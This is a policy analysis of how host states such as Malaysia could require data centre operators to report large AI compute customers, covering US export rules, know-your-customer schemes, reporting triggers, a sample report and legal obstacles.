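The bureau requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must find out whether anyone in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country owns or controls a customer, directly or through other companies. This inquiry is wider than the licence test. For example, if a Chinese investor owns 30% of a Singapore company that has no parent, renting chips to the company shouldn't require a licence, because its headquarters is in Singapore, but the operator is still supposed to discover the investor's stake. The operator might also have to consider influence that doesn't come from shares, such as a lender's claim on the company's equipment.

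The rule also applies to computing power provided indirectly, so an operator that sells capacity to a reseller in Singapore has to consider who buys from the reseller. The text doesn't specify how many layers of resale the operator must check, and what it is responsible for knowing will probably depend on the warning signs. For example, an operator should ask more questions about a reseller with no staff that suddenly orders 5,000 GPUs than about an established university network.

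Whether the licence requirement applies also depends on the customer's workload. It doesn't cover "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show each person. The bureau exempted these systems because it says they don't pose the same threat to national security. Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, run recommenders on a huge scale, so the exemption could cover a large amount of Chinese demand.

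To rely on it, the operator has to establish the link of attribution that its ordinary records support least. Identity documents show that a customer is a retailer, but a retailer can also train language models. The hardware tests described earlier mostly separated training from inference, and recommenders need both. Some recommenders now use language models themselves, which makes the category hard to define as well as to detect. An assistant that answers a shopper's question and then suggests three products could arguably fall inside or outside it.

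Workloads can also change quickly. If recommenders don't count towards the threshold, a Chinese retailer might rent 30,000,000 TPP, use 20,000,000 for recommendations and 10,000,000 for a chatbot, and need no licence. If it moved another 3,000,000 to the chatbot one night when few people were shopping, the non-exempt part would reach 13,000,000, but the retailer's bill would not change. In practice, an operator would probably ask the customer for a written declaration and dedicate machines to the exempt work. It would then rely mostly on the customer's word about the workload.

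Under the rule, the operator collects ownership information from customers, keeps it in its compliance files and gives it to the US government, rather than the host state, when applying for a licence. A customer from India or France, or one below the threshold, may not appear in any application. The rule therefore doesn't create a register of tenants, even for the United States.

### Host states that register facilities

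Elsewhere, governments have mostly regulated data centres for energy use or cyber security, and have asked for information that suits those purposes. Norway's Electronic Communications Act, in force since January 2025, requires data centre operators to register with the communications authority and give details of their owners, managers and services. The government wanted a better picture of an industry that uses a lot of electricity, including for cryptocurrency mining. The register shows what kind of service a site offers but not who buys it.

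No European Union law gives governments a list of cloud tenants. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to identify their owner and operator and to report their energy use, water use and waste heat each year. The cyber-security directive known as NIS2 requires cloud and data centre companies to register their own names and contact details. NIS2 also requires companies that register internet domain names to collect and verify information about the buyers, but it does not require cloud companies to do the same for their customers, even those renting 10,000 GPUs.

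Europe's Digital Operational Resilience Act collects information from cloud customers instead of cloud operators. Since January 2025, it has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to their supervisors. A supervisor can use these registers to find out which banks depend on a given cloud without asking the cloud company. This works because banks already have supervisors. An AI developer with no European licence to lose would have much less reason to report its contracts.

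The EU's AI Act also relies on the customer, because the model's developer must notify the Commission of a very large training run. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on the companies that develop very large models. Japan's AI law of 2025 depends mainly on voluntary cooperation. None of these laws requires a cloud operator in Seoul or Tokyo to tell the government who is training a model.

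Britain's 2018 cyber-security regulations require larger cloud companies to register themselves, and a bill that the government introduced in November 2025 would extend the regulations to data centres of 1 megawatt or more. Singapore amended its Cybersecurity Act in 2024 so that it could designate major cloud and data centre companies and require them to report cyber incidents. The disclosures that Malaysia was considering in early November 2026 would cover the operator, the site and the number of GPUs. All three would help a government find the company that holds the customer records, but none requires the company to submit those records.

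### How the laws apply to Megaspeed

| Measure | Who has to act | About whom, and what | When, and to which government | Names tenants? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India, 2022 | Cloud and data centre firms | All customers: name, ownership, purpose | Kept at least five years after the customer leaves; to India on demand | Yes, in the firm's records |
| US proposal, 2024: identity checks | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Foreign customers and their beneficial owners | Checks certified yearly to the US | Yes, in the provider's records |
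| US proposal, 2024: training reports | US cloud providers | Foreign customers training very large models: identity, size and dates of the run | Within 15 days, to the US | Yes |
| US data centre approval, 2024 | Data centre seeking approval | The site and its operator | Before chips are shipped, to the US | Approves facilities |
| US, January 2026 | Exporters of chips to China or Macau | Intended remote users tied to eight destinations | With the licence application, to the US | Yes, some |
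| US, November 2026 | Exporters and data centre operators | Customers tied to embargoed countries or Macau: headquarters, ownership, amount of computing | Before supply, or within 90 days for existing services; licence from the US | Only through licence applications |
| Norway, 2025 | Data centre operators | Owners, managers, type of service | On registration, to Norway | No, facilities only |
| EU energy reporting, 2023 | Data centres of 500 kilowatts or more | Owner, operator, energy and water use | Yearly, to the EU or a member state | No, facilities only |

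In the Megaspeed case, Malaysia lacked the name of Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. A register like Norway's would have given it the name of the landlord or of Speedmatrix, and it already had both. The 2024 US proposal would not have applied to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company using its own machines, and the January 2026 rule concerns exports to China.

A law like India's would have required Speedmatrix to record Apex's name, ownership and purpose. The ministry could have asked for those records if it had a reason and the power to do so. Records of contracts between Megaspeed's subsidiaries might still have named only a sister company.

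The November 2026 rule deals with that problem because it covers indirect access. Apex's largest listed addition of capacity, 44,820 petaflops, is about 717,000,000 TPP at 16-bit precision, or about 60 times the threshold. Alibaba is headquartered in Hangzhou. If the rule had been in force, Speedmatrix would have needed a licence to provide that capacity, unless Alibaba was using nearly all of it for product recommendations. Speedmatrix would have applied to the US government, and Malaysia would have learned about the application only if one of them had chosen to share it.

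## What a host state's reporting rule would have to specify

A host state that wanted to receive names like Apex's routinely would have to write its own rule, because the US rule of November 2026 sends such information to Washington. It could model the rule on the know-your-customer (KYC) duty in banking, which requires banks to verify who a customer is before or while serving it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts that duty to the cloud, but it was written for the US government, so a host state would have to change some parts.

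### The Egan and Heim scheme

The scheme applies only to customers whose total computing passes a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used for models like GPT-4, which cost an estimated US$50 million to train, and reviewing the figure regularly. The operator can convert the chip-hours on the bill into operations without looking at the customer's work. It notes when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reaches 100% without having passed the identity checks loses access.

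To check a corporate customer, the operator collects its proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number, along with each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. It compares these with government registers, asks what the computing is for and, where relevant, looks into anyone the customer sublets to. Afterwards it watches for unexpected activity, such as signs of training on an account opened for inference.

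A rule could require the operator to report only customers who fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The profile might include companies on a sanctions list, companies with strong links to a country of concern or with unclear funding, and anyone asking for far more computing than today's leading models need. The operator would keep records on everyone else but not send them in. This would suit a government mainly worried about adversaries. A host that wants to know who is training large models on its soil needs reports on every customer above the threshold, because otherwise it would not learn about a Swiss or Indian company that passed the checks.

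The warnings also give the operator the least time to check the largest customers. At 40% of peak speed, a customer with 2,500 H100s takes 117 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and the 80% warning leaves the operator 23 days to finish its checks. A customer with 16,384 H100s takes 18 days, which leaves the operator less than four days after the warning. With 50,000 H100s, the operator has 28 hours.

Egan and Heim expected operators to know about such customers well in advance. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a later submission to the US government, Heim and Egan (2023) wrote that customers who wanted more than about 512 chips usually had to negotiate with the operator, but they attributed this to a shortage of chips at the time. A safer rule would make the operator finish its checks before handing over a large cluster, however much computing the customer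 expects to do.

### Landlord, operator or reseller

The landlord is the easiest party for a host state to find, since it owns a building and holds permits. But its records identify the operator and not the operator's customers, so Malaysia would have learned nothing new about Speedmatrix by requiring landlords to report. The operator assigns chips to accounts, so it can report each account and how much computing it used. A reseller may be the only company that knows the final customer, but it may have no office in the host country.

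The main duty therefore belongs with the operator. The rule should define an operator as whoever assigns the chips to users, because companies' own labels vary. An AI developer that leases a hall and fills it with its own chips would be an operator, even if its landlord calls it a tenant. Landlords could have the smaller duty of naming the company that runs the machines in each hall, so that an operator couldn't stay unknown by not registering.

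### Customers of resellers

The US proposal of 2024 would have made cloud companies responsible for their foreign resellers' identity checks, as Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* explains. A host state could reach resellers abroad the same way. It may have no power over them directly, but it can forbid the operator on its territory to sell to a reseller that won't name its customers.

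Resellers can reasonably object to giving the operator their customer lists, because the lists are valuable and the operator may compete with them for the same customers. A reseller could instead file its customers' names directly with the host government and give the operator a reference number for each. The operator would put that number in its own report, and the government would match the two. Without the names, however, the operator couldn't check customers against a sanctions list, so the government would have to do that quickly itself.

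The rule also has to state how far down the chain of companies the operator must report. Egan and Heim's "where relevant" leaves this to the operator's judgement. A stricter version would require the operator to name every company down to the one that uses the chips itself, and would count sister companies, such as Speedmatrix's in Singapore, as links in the chain.

A host state could introduce these duties in stages. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* covers identity checks, foreign resellers and reports of large training runs in separate sections. The state could copy the first two sections and add training reports once operators had the customer records to support them.

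### A trigger based on chips

The simplest trigger is the number of chips a customer holds. The US rule of November 2026 uses this trigger, with a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, and the threshold equals about 758 H100s.

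US rules also use TPP to grade single chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule cites Nvidia's H200 as a chip with a TPP below 21,000. A host state that uses TPP should specify that its reporting threshold applies to a customer's combined TPP, not to each chip's.

At 40% of peak, 758 H100s would reach the EU's threshold as follows:

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP per second

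10^25 ÷ (3.0 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 386 days

That is far longer than a typical large training run, so a customer just above the US trigger probably isn't training a model of that size. The US government chose the number to limit how much computing certain companies could use to run models as well as train them.

The table shows the effects of other triggers. The last column gives the largest number of customers that could be above each trigger at once at a site with 50,000 H100s.

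| Trigger (total TPP) | H100s needed to exceed it | Time to 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak | Most customers above it at one site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,200,000 | 76 | 10.6 years | 657 |
| 12,000,000 | 759 | 386 days | 65 |
| 50,000,000 | 3,160 | 93 days | 15 |
| 120,000,000 | 7,584 | 39 days | 6 |

The lowest trigger would cover start-ups and university groups with ten servers, and almost none of them could train a very large model. It might still suit a government enforcing sanctions, which cares more about who the customers are than how much computing they do. The highest trigger would produce at most six reports from the site, but it would miss a customer with 5,000 chips, who could exceed the EU's threshold in 59 days.

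A trigger of 50,000,000 TPP looks about right for a three-month run, but some customers use their chips more efficiently than assumed in the table. To catch every run of 10^25 FLOP that finishes within four months at up to 60% of peak, the trigger would have to be about 25,700,000 TPP, or 1,625 H100s. Training with 8-bit numbers doubles the chip's speed but leaves its TPP almost unchanged, so catching those runs too would require a trigger of about 12,900,000. Few customers are likely to reach 60% of the 8-bit peak. Still, a cautious host would set a trigger close to the American figure, even though the US government had a different aim.

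### A trigger based on chip-hours or FLOP

A chip trigger also catches short rentals that hardly matter. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds 12,000,000 TPP but performs only about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the EU's threshold.

Counting chip-hours avoids this. At 40% of peak, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, which would cost US$35 million at the US$5 an hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023. Chip-hours appear on the bill, so the operator and the customer have little to dispute. But an old chip does less computation in an hour than a new one, so the rule would have to weight the hours by each chip's TPP.

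FLOP are closest to what the host cares about, and Egan and Heim chose them for their threshold, but the operator has to estimate what share of peak speed the chips reached. 10^25 FLOP takes 14 million H100-hours at 20% of peak and 4.7 million at 60%. The rule could require every operator to assume 60%. Operators would then report some customers who had done only a third of the estimated computing, but they would rarely miss one who had passed the threshold, at least with 16-bit numbers.

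Even an exact total for an account wouldn't give the size of a training run. Developers try many versions of a model before the final one, and Egan and Heim estimate that this can raise the total to between two and four times the computing used in the final run. A customer billed for 10^25 FLOP might have used only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the final run.

Any running total of compute also needs a time window, or every long-standing customer will eventually exceed the threshold. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP in any twelve months, a customer that kept its chips busy all year would need about 800 H100s to cross it, which is nearly the same as the US chip trigger. The choice between a compute threshold and a chip trigger mainly affects customers who rent many chips for a short time.

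A host state could sensibly use both a chip trigger and a FLOP trigger. The operator would use the first to determine which customers to identify before giving them access to the machines, and the second to determine which training runs to report. Heim and colleagues recommend measuring the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer that trains a model partly with one operator and partly with another may have a modest total at each, but its rate at either would still be that of a very large run.

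For customers below the triggers, Heim and Egan suggested that operators report every six months, and only on how much computing they sell to each region. A host could ask for totals by the customer's home country, without names. If use by companies from one country tripled in half a year, the government would know to ask about those companies first.

### Adding up a corporate group

Suppose four subsidiaries of one company each rent 200 H100s. Each has about 3,200,000 TPP, well below the US trigger, but together they have 12,700,000. A rule that adds up usage by ultimate parent would apply to them.

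The operator has to find out who owns its smaller customers too, since it can't add accounts together until it knows they belong to the same group. A minimum account size would limit this work. If the rule ignored accounts with fewer than 64 chips, a group would need 13 accounts to rent 759 chips without being counted, which is possible but conspicuous.

Some companies have no single parent. The suspended US rule on affiliates of listed companies uses a different test, which adds together direct and indirect holdings by several listed companies and counts the total towards a 50% threshold, according to Kharon, which sells sanctions-screening data. If one listed company owned 30% of a customer and another owned 25%, the rule would cover the customer even though neither is its parent.

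That works for sanctions, but it is awkward for measuring computing because the same chips could count towards several owners. A host could add up usage by parent and ask separately for every stake of 25% or more. It should also specify that a parent must be a company, because if a state could be a parent, the operator might have to treat all the state's companies as one customer.

A government that receives reports from every operator can also add up what a customer rents from all of them. To do this, it needs each report to include a common identifier, such as the parent company's registration number, and it needs operators to start reporting somewhat below the main trigger. Heim and Egan proposed that operators instead compare their near-threshold customers using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names on both lists. This would be useful across borders,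 where no single government receives all the reports.

### Notice before or after a run

Notice before a run gives the host time to ask for safety tests or object to the customer. Heim and colleagues suggest an operator could withhold the chips until the developer proves it has notified the government. If the report comes only after the run, the developer may already have copied the finished model to another country.

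Developers would object to the delay. At US$5 per chip-hour, 16,384 H100s cost nearly US$2 million a day, even when idle. Plans also change, so an early notice may describe a run that never happens or turns out to be twice as large. A report after the run can give the actual dates and chip-hours.

The 2024 US proposal, with its 15-day deadline, lay in between. According to Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the New Rules Regulating Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), the 15 days ran from the transaction or from when the operator knew that one was very likely, and the rule covered any transaction that "could result" in the training of a large model. The 15 days could therefore have started when the operator signed a contract for a suitable cluster.

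If a customer started training on the day it signed, a report 15 days later would be in time for some runs. A customer with 16,384 H100s would pass 10^25 FLOP three days after the report, but one with 50,000 would have passed it nine days before the report.

A short notice before the operator hands over the chips, followed by a full report within 15 days of the end of the run, would avoid most of these problems. The notice needs only the customer's identity, the number of chips and the planned dates, all of which are in the contract. The chips need not sit idle if the host only has to acknowledge the notice, not approve it. The operator should also have to update the notice if the customer adds enough chips to trigger reporting or starts training on an account opened for another purpose.

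### Operators that train their own models

A rule that covers only customers misses operators that train their own models, because there is no customer to report for that training. If a hyperscaler had 50,000 H100s in Johor and rented out 20,000, it could use the other 30,000 to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in under ten days and still file an accurate report that listed only its tenants.

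Egan and Heim wanted to leave room to cover in-house computing but thought the US government would probably need new legal authority to do so. Heim and colleagues argue more firmly that a company should not escape the rule by describing its use as internal. A host state can cover in-house use by requiring reports on every "user" and defining the term to include the operator and its affiliates. It could also ask the operator to account for every chip at the site. In the Johor example, a list of tenants using 20,000 of the 50,000 chips would then leave 30,000 unexplained.

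An operator that develops AI in its own cloud would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues warn that operators and developers have unusually strong incentives to report falsely when they are the same company or close partners, and recommend extra outside scrutiny in those cases. The host state has less reason to trust such a report than one about an ordinary tenant, whose interests differ from the operator's.

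Some hyperscalers' schedulers move the companies' own jobs between regions, so the report should give both the computing done in the host country and the run's total across all locations.

### Companies that buy access to a model

Many companies use AI by paying an AI company to answer requests with its model. The AI company rents the chips, so the operator's report would name the AI company but not its customers.

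The US proposal's definition excluded most services that offer access to ready-made models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, it covered services on which a customer can run software that is "not predefined". Heim and colleagues also leave out access to ready-made models, though they would include some platforms that give customers enough freedom over what they run. A service that fine-tunes a model on a customer's data is a borderline case, because the customer ends up with a changed model but may never choose any of the software.

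Lowering the chip trigger wouldn't help. Suppose a sanctioned bank processes 10 billion tokens a month with a 70-billion-parameter model. At two operations per parameter for each token, that takes 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP a month, which one or two H100s could handle at 40% of peak. Even at a tenth of peak, the bank would need only about half a dozen chips, and it would share them with the AI company's other customers.

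This gap is acceptable in a rule about large training runs, because the bank isn't training anything. A host that wants to enforce sanctions needs to impose a separate duty on the companies that sell access to models, since they know who their customers are and the operator doesn't.

### A sample report

The report can be shorter than the operator's file. It can omit owners' home addresses and identity numbers, which help the operator verify who the owners are, because the host state can request those details if it needs them. Omitting them would reduce the harm if someone stole the government's database.

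The example below is a report filed after a run. All the companies and people are invented. Velmora Robotics, a Singapore company with a Swiss parent, has rented chips in Malaysia through a reseller.

| Field | Entry | Link of attribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator and site | Kestrel Straits Compute, Johor, Hall 3 | Hardware to account |
| Chips | 4,096 Nvidia H100s (64,800,000 TPP) | Hardware to account |
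| Account and dates | KS-20417, 1 March to 29 May 2027 | Hardware to account |
| Billed use | 8,847,360 chip-hours | Hardware to account |
| Account holder | Palmgate Cloud, Singapore (reseller) | Account to legal customer |
| Final customer | Velmora Robotics, Singapore, with registration number | Account to legal customer |
| Who directs the work | Velmora's engineering team in Zurich | Account to legal customer |
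| Ultimate parent | Velmora Holding, headquartered in Zurich | Customer to controlling firm |
| Owners of 25% or more | L. Brunner (38%), T. Aebi (27%) | Customer to controlling firm |
| Evidence of ownership | Parent's share register, seen 10 February 2027 | Customer to controlling firm |
| Declared work | Training one model to control warehouse robots | Customer to workload |
| Operator's observation | Network traffic consistent with one training job on all the chips | Customer to workload |
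| Estimated computing | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak; 6.3 × 10^24 at 20%, 1.9 × 10^25 at 60% | Customer to workload |
| Part of a larger run elsewhere? | No, according to the customer | Customer to workload |
| Confidential computing | Off | Customer to workload |
| Earlier notice | Filed 15 February 2027 | None |
| Date of this report | 12 June 2027 | None |

The link from hardware to account is the strongest, because every entry comes from Kestrel's own systems. The link to the legal customer depends on Palmgate having passed on Velmora's name. If the rule had required only the account holder's identity, the host state would have recorded a Singapore reseller and nothing about Zurich. The ownership entries are only as reliable as the share register, which Velmora supplied.

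The report only partly establishes the link to the workload. Kestrel's measurements support the claim that Velmora was training a model, but the detail about warehouse robots comes from Velmora itself. The estimated computing ranges from below to above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a host that applied this threshold would have to ask Velmora for the number of parameters and training tokens to find out whether the model had crossed it.

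## Whether a host state can compel foreign operators to report

The sample report was easy to obtain because Kestrel, the operator, was a company in Johor that had all the records. Large foreign cloud operators seldom keep all their records in one local company. One company in the group may own the building, another may sign the customer contracts and a third may keep the billing database, each in a different country. The host state may have power over only the company that owns the building.

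### Which company signs the contract

Amazon assigns cloud customers to its subsidiaries by the customer's location, regardless of where the chips are. Under the standard AWS agreement, a customer with an account in France contracts with a Luxembourg company, Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL. A customer in Singapore contracts with a Singapore company, and customers in countries that the agreement doesn't list contract with the American one. A French customer that rents servers in Amazon's Malaysian region still contracts with the Luxembourg company.

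A Malaysian official who ordered the local Amazon company to produce its customer contracts might therefore receive only those of Malaysian customers, even if the company fully complied. A neocloud can be divided similarly, as the contracts between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries suggest.

Under international law, a state can make rules about what foreigners do with machines on its territory, but it can't search an office or seize money in another country without that country's consent. Some states have still put pressure on companies abroad. A Belgian prosecutor asked Yahoo, which had no office in Belgium, to identify the users of email accounts linked to a fraud. Yahoo argued that Belgium should go through the US government. In December 2015, more than six years after the first judgment, Belgium's highest court upheld a fine of €44,000 because Yahoo took an active part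 in the Belgian economy.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce records that it possesses or controls, wherever they are stored. This works well for the United States because the parent companies are based there, and a parent can usually demand its subsidiary's files. If Malaysia copied the wording, it would mostly be asking subsidiaries for their parents' files, which the subsidiaries may have no right to see.

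A host state can avoid this problem by regulating the machines on its territory. It could forbid anyone to assign chips there to a user unless a local company already has a record of who that user is. The parent company could keep its main database anywhere, but it would have to send the local company a copy of that user's entry before the job started.

### Licences, permits and power supply

A reporting rule needs a penalty that the operator cares about. The host state already controls several things a data centre can't do without, and could make reporting a condition of any of them.

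| Lever | Whom it binds | When it applies | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment approval | The project's sponsor | Before construction | Older approvals lack the condition |
| Grid supply | Whoever has the electricity contract, often the landlord | As long as the site draws power | Cutting it off stops every tenant's work |
| Chip import permit | The importer, usually the operator | When the chips arrive | Customers may change afterwards |
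| Operating licence | Whoever assigns chips to users | As long as the operator does business | May need a new law |

An operating licence fits best because it binds the company that holds the customer records for as long as it has customers. Malaysia may soon have a suitable law. Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026) reports that a Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill is expected to go to the cabinet in 2027. The bill's stated aims are to address energy and water use and ensure that investments benefit the local digital economy.

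The trade ministry has also described a law that would make operators disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. It is unclear whether this is the same bill. Neither description mentions customers, but a government already drafting duties for operators could add customer reporting. A new law will take time, and Malaysia might be able to require this sooner through the light "class licence" that it has required of cloud companies since 2022.

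Malaysia's government could make reporting a condition of approving electricity supply for data centre projects that don't yet have power. The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026) reports that 12.3 gigawatts had been approved and that the government expects data centres' maximum demand to reach 8.39 gigawatts by 2030. The country's 117 approved projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts. If the 12.3 and 23.5 gigawatt figures measure the same thing, nearly half of the planned demand still needs a supply approval.

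Malaysia has shown that it is willing to impose terms at this point. Operators will have to pay for reserved capacity they don't use, according to The Star's *Data centres must pay for unused power allocations, says Johari* (2026). But whoever buys the electricity can be charged directly, while a duty to name customers would have to pass from the landlord to the operator through the lease. Disconnection is also too broad a penalty. If one of fifty tenants at a site were a reseller that withheld a name, cutting the power would stop the work of the other 49.

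A host would do better to start with fines, then bar the operator from taking new customers, and then from importing more chips. An operator that left instead would have to abandon its building, and in Malaysia it would also need a permit to take high-performance US chips with it.

### Foreign laws and private promises

An American operator might reply that the US Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids it to answer. The act limits what companies that offer storage or processing to the public may disclose, and it treats the contents of customers' communications differently from records about the customers.

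The US Stored Communications Act generally bars a provider from disclosing contents to a foreign government unless that government has a special agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. The act also bars providers from disclosing customer records to a "governmental entity", which it defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States, but it expressly lets them give these records to anyone else. A Malaysian ministry is not a governmental entity in this sense, so the act doesn't stop an American operator from volunteering a customer's name, payment details and chip-hours to Malaysia, though it restricts volunteering them to the FBI.

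Most of the sample report consists of such records. A customer's code and training data would probably count as contents. The operator's observation that network traffic looked like one training job is less clear-cut, but it is probably a record too, because the operator made the measurement itself without reading any messages.

European data-protection law poses more of a problem. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, not companies, so in the sample report it would not cover Velmora's name or its chip-hours. It would cover the names of Velmora's two main shareholders if the company handling them were in the EU. That company could be an American hyperscaler's Luxembourg subsidiary. Under the GDPR, a legal duty justifies processing personal data only if it comes from EU or member-state law, and a foreign authority's order doesn't by itself justify sending the data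 abroad, so the operator would need another legal ground. The host state could reduce the problem by having the customer file its owners' names directly with the state.

Malaysia's data-protection act allows companies to process personal data to meet a legal obligation, so an operator could report names without breaking it. But the act exempts the federal and state governments, so it would no longer protect the names once they reached a ministry. The reporting law would need its own limits on who may see the names and for how long.

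Chinese operators face a different restriction under China's Data Security Law of 2021, which forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Lawyers could argue over whether a trade ministry collecting routine reports is a law-enforcement body. The restriction should not apply to a customer record that the operator created and kept in Malaysia, which is another reason to insist on a local copy.

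Confidentiality clauses in customer contracts are a smaller obstacle, since they normally allow disclosures that the law requires. They are a reason for the host to make reporting compulsory, because an operator that joined a voluntary scheme might break its contracts without the defence that a compulsory rule would give it.

Trade agreements also limit how a state can design a reporting rule. Malaysia and Singapore both belong to the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, whose members agree to let business data cross borders. With some exceptions, members may not require companies to use local computing facilities as a condition of doing business, or require a foreign supplier to open a local office before it sells services across the border. A duty to give the government a copy of certain records fits these commitments fairly well. A ban on taking the records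 out of the country would be much harder to defend, and so would a rule that applied only to foreign operators.

### Standing reports and single orders

Governments more often obtain customer records one case at a time. For example, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, lets a judge or prosecutor in one member state order a service provider in another to produce data for a criminal case, wherever the data is stored. The provider has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, and fines can reach 2% of its worldwide turnover. Providers from outside the EU that offer services there must name a representative in the EU to receive orders. If an order conflicts with the law of a non-EU country, the provider can object and a court decides.

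A host state could copy much of this. With a named representative, officials would not have to work out which Amazon company to write to, and a procedure for objections would let operators cite the GDPR or Chinese law instead of simply refusing to report.

But an official has to suspect a crime before issuing such an order, and training a large model usually isn't a crime. The official also needs to know whom to ask about. In 2024 Malaysia had no particular reason to send an order to Speedmatrix, so even a well-drafted power to do so would have gone unused. A safety-testing rule needs the names of customers whom nobody suspects, and a standing duty to report provides them.

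Standing duties collect more information about innocent customers than individual orders do, which is a reason to keep the routine report short and use individual orders for the rest. The host state might automatically receive the customer's name, parent company and chip count, but have to give a reason before demanding share registers or payment records.

### Objections from customers and operators

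The most developed privacy objection comes from American constitutional law. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that forcing a cloud company to give the government access to customers' data may be an unconstitutional search, particularly if the customers use encryption or confidential computing. A company that inspects customers' data only because the government told it to may count as the government's agent, in which case the constitutional limits on searches would still apply. Lu also argues that making a company write decryption tools would be compelled speech.

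Lu concludes that the US government can probably require reports of objective measures such as processing power and training time, because American courts give weaker protection to information that people hand over to a company in the ordinary course of business. The 2024 US proposal went further and would have required operators to report models according to their potential for malicious use. Lu points out that the draft didn't explain how to assess this potential, and that operators might have had to look at training data to comply.

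The US Constitution doesn't bind Malaysia, but the distinction is a good one for any host to adopt. It largely matches the Stored Communications Act's line between records and contents. In the sample report, the entry closest to that line is Kestrel's judgement about what the traffic indicated. A cautious host could ask only for the traffic measurements and have its own staff judge what they indicate.

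Some of the privacy objection remains, because a government could use a customer register to watch a newspaper or an opposition group. A trigger of 50,000,000 TPP, or about 3,160 H100s, would keep nearly all such customers off the register, but the much lower trigger of 76 H100s that might suit sanctions enforcement would not.

Businesses worry more about exposing commercial secrets. A rival that learned a company had booked 16,384 chips from March to May could guess when that company would release its next model. Tax offices and competition authorities already handle similar information under secrecy laws, and the report needn't include prices. The worry is harder to address where the government owns part of a local competitor, because advance notice of a run is the part of the report most valuable to a rival.

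Foreign customers may distrust the government asking for information. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes French AI experts warning President Macron that the US plan threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". A host state has a better claim to information about machines on its own soil than the US government had to information about French companies, but a foreign customer, such as a Swiss firm renting chips in Johor, may not see the difference.

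The cost of reporting looks small next to the cost of renting the hardware. At a site with 50,000 H100s, at most 15 customers can exceed 50,000,000 TPP at once. If each report takes a compliance officer 80 hours at US$100 an hour, 15 reports cost US$120,000. If the chips rent for US$2 an hour each and stay busy all year, the site earns US$876 million, so the reports cost about 0.01% of its revenue.

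The main expense in reporting is finding out who owns the customers. Allison and Triolo noted in 2024 that cloud companies could see who used a lot of computing but would need new procedures to collect facts about training and safety, and would mostly depend on the customer for them. But the US rule has required operators to investigate customers' ownership since November 2026, so a host state that asks for the results adds little to operators' costs, as long as it accepts the same definitions of parent and headquarters.

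The US rule also weakens the argument that customers will move to a less demanding country. A Chinese-owned company that needs more than 12,000,000 TPP will meet the same American licence requirement in Johor, Dubai or São Paulo. But customers that face no such requirement, such as an Indian or German company, might well choose a host that doesn't ask for their names. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are neighbours that compete for the same projects. If they adopted a common reporting form, an operator would gain less by threatening to take a project from one to another.

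### Malaysia and Singapore answer Washington

On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari, said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, according to AsiaOne. The US government announced its rule on remote access four days later. By 18 November, AsiaOne reported, Malaysia was investigating the company and Johari was telling operators to comply with the US rule because the chips were strategic assets. He said the rule would give investors "clear direction". Earlier press attention to Megaspeed may explain part of the change.

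Malaysia has some of the most affected data centres, but a day before the rule took effect, Johari still didn't have the details. He said the country was asking the US embassy and trade representatives about licensing and about data centre services to third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The ministry would write to all 117 approved projects once Washington had officially told it what the rule required.

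Singapore was more guarded. Within hours of the announcement, two ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). They said Singapore did not condone companies using their association with it to get round other countries' laws. They were also discussing with US officials how to secure "trusted access for Singapore companies", presumably because only American firms are exempt from the new shipping licence.

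Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, reports on two other governments. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said officials would scrutinise companies more closely, "especially data centers". Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects. None of the four governments announced in response that it would require operators to report their customers to the state.

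All four have reason to look cooperative. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion", which might face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export-control system. It might also blacklist foreign companies and people involved, or temporarily ban exports to them. The summary of the rule gives no test for what counts as tolerating evasion.

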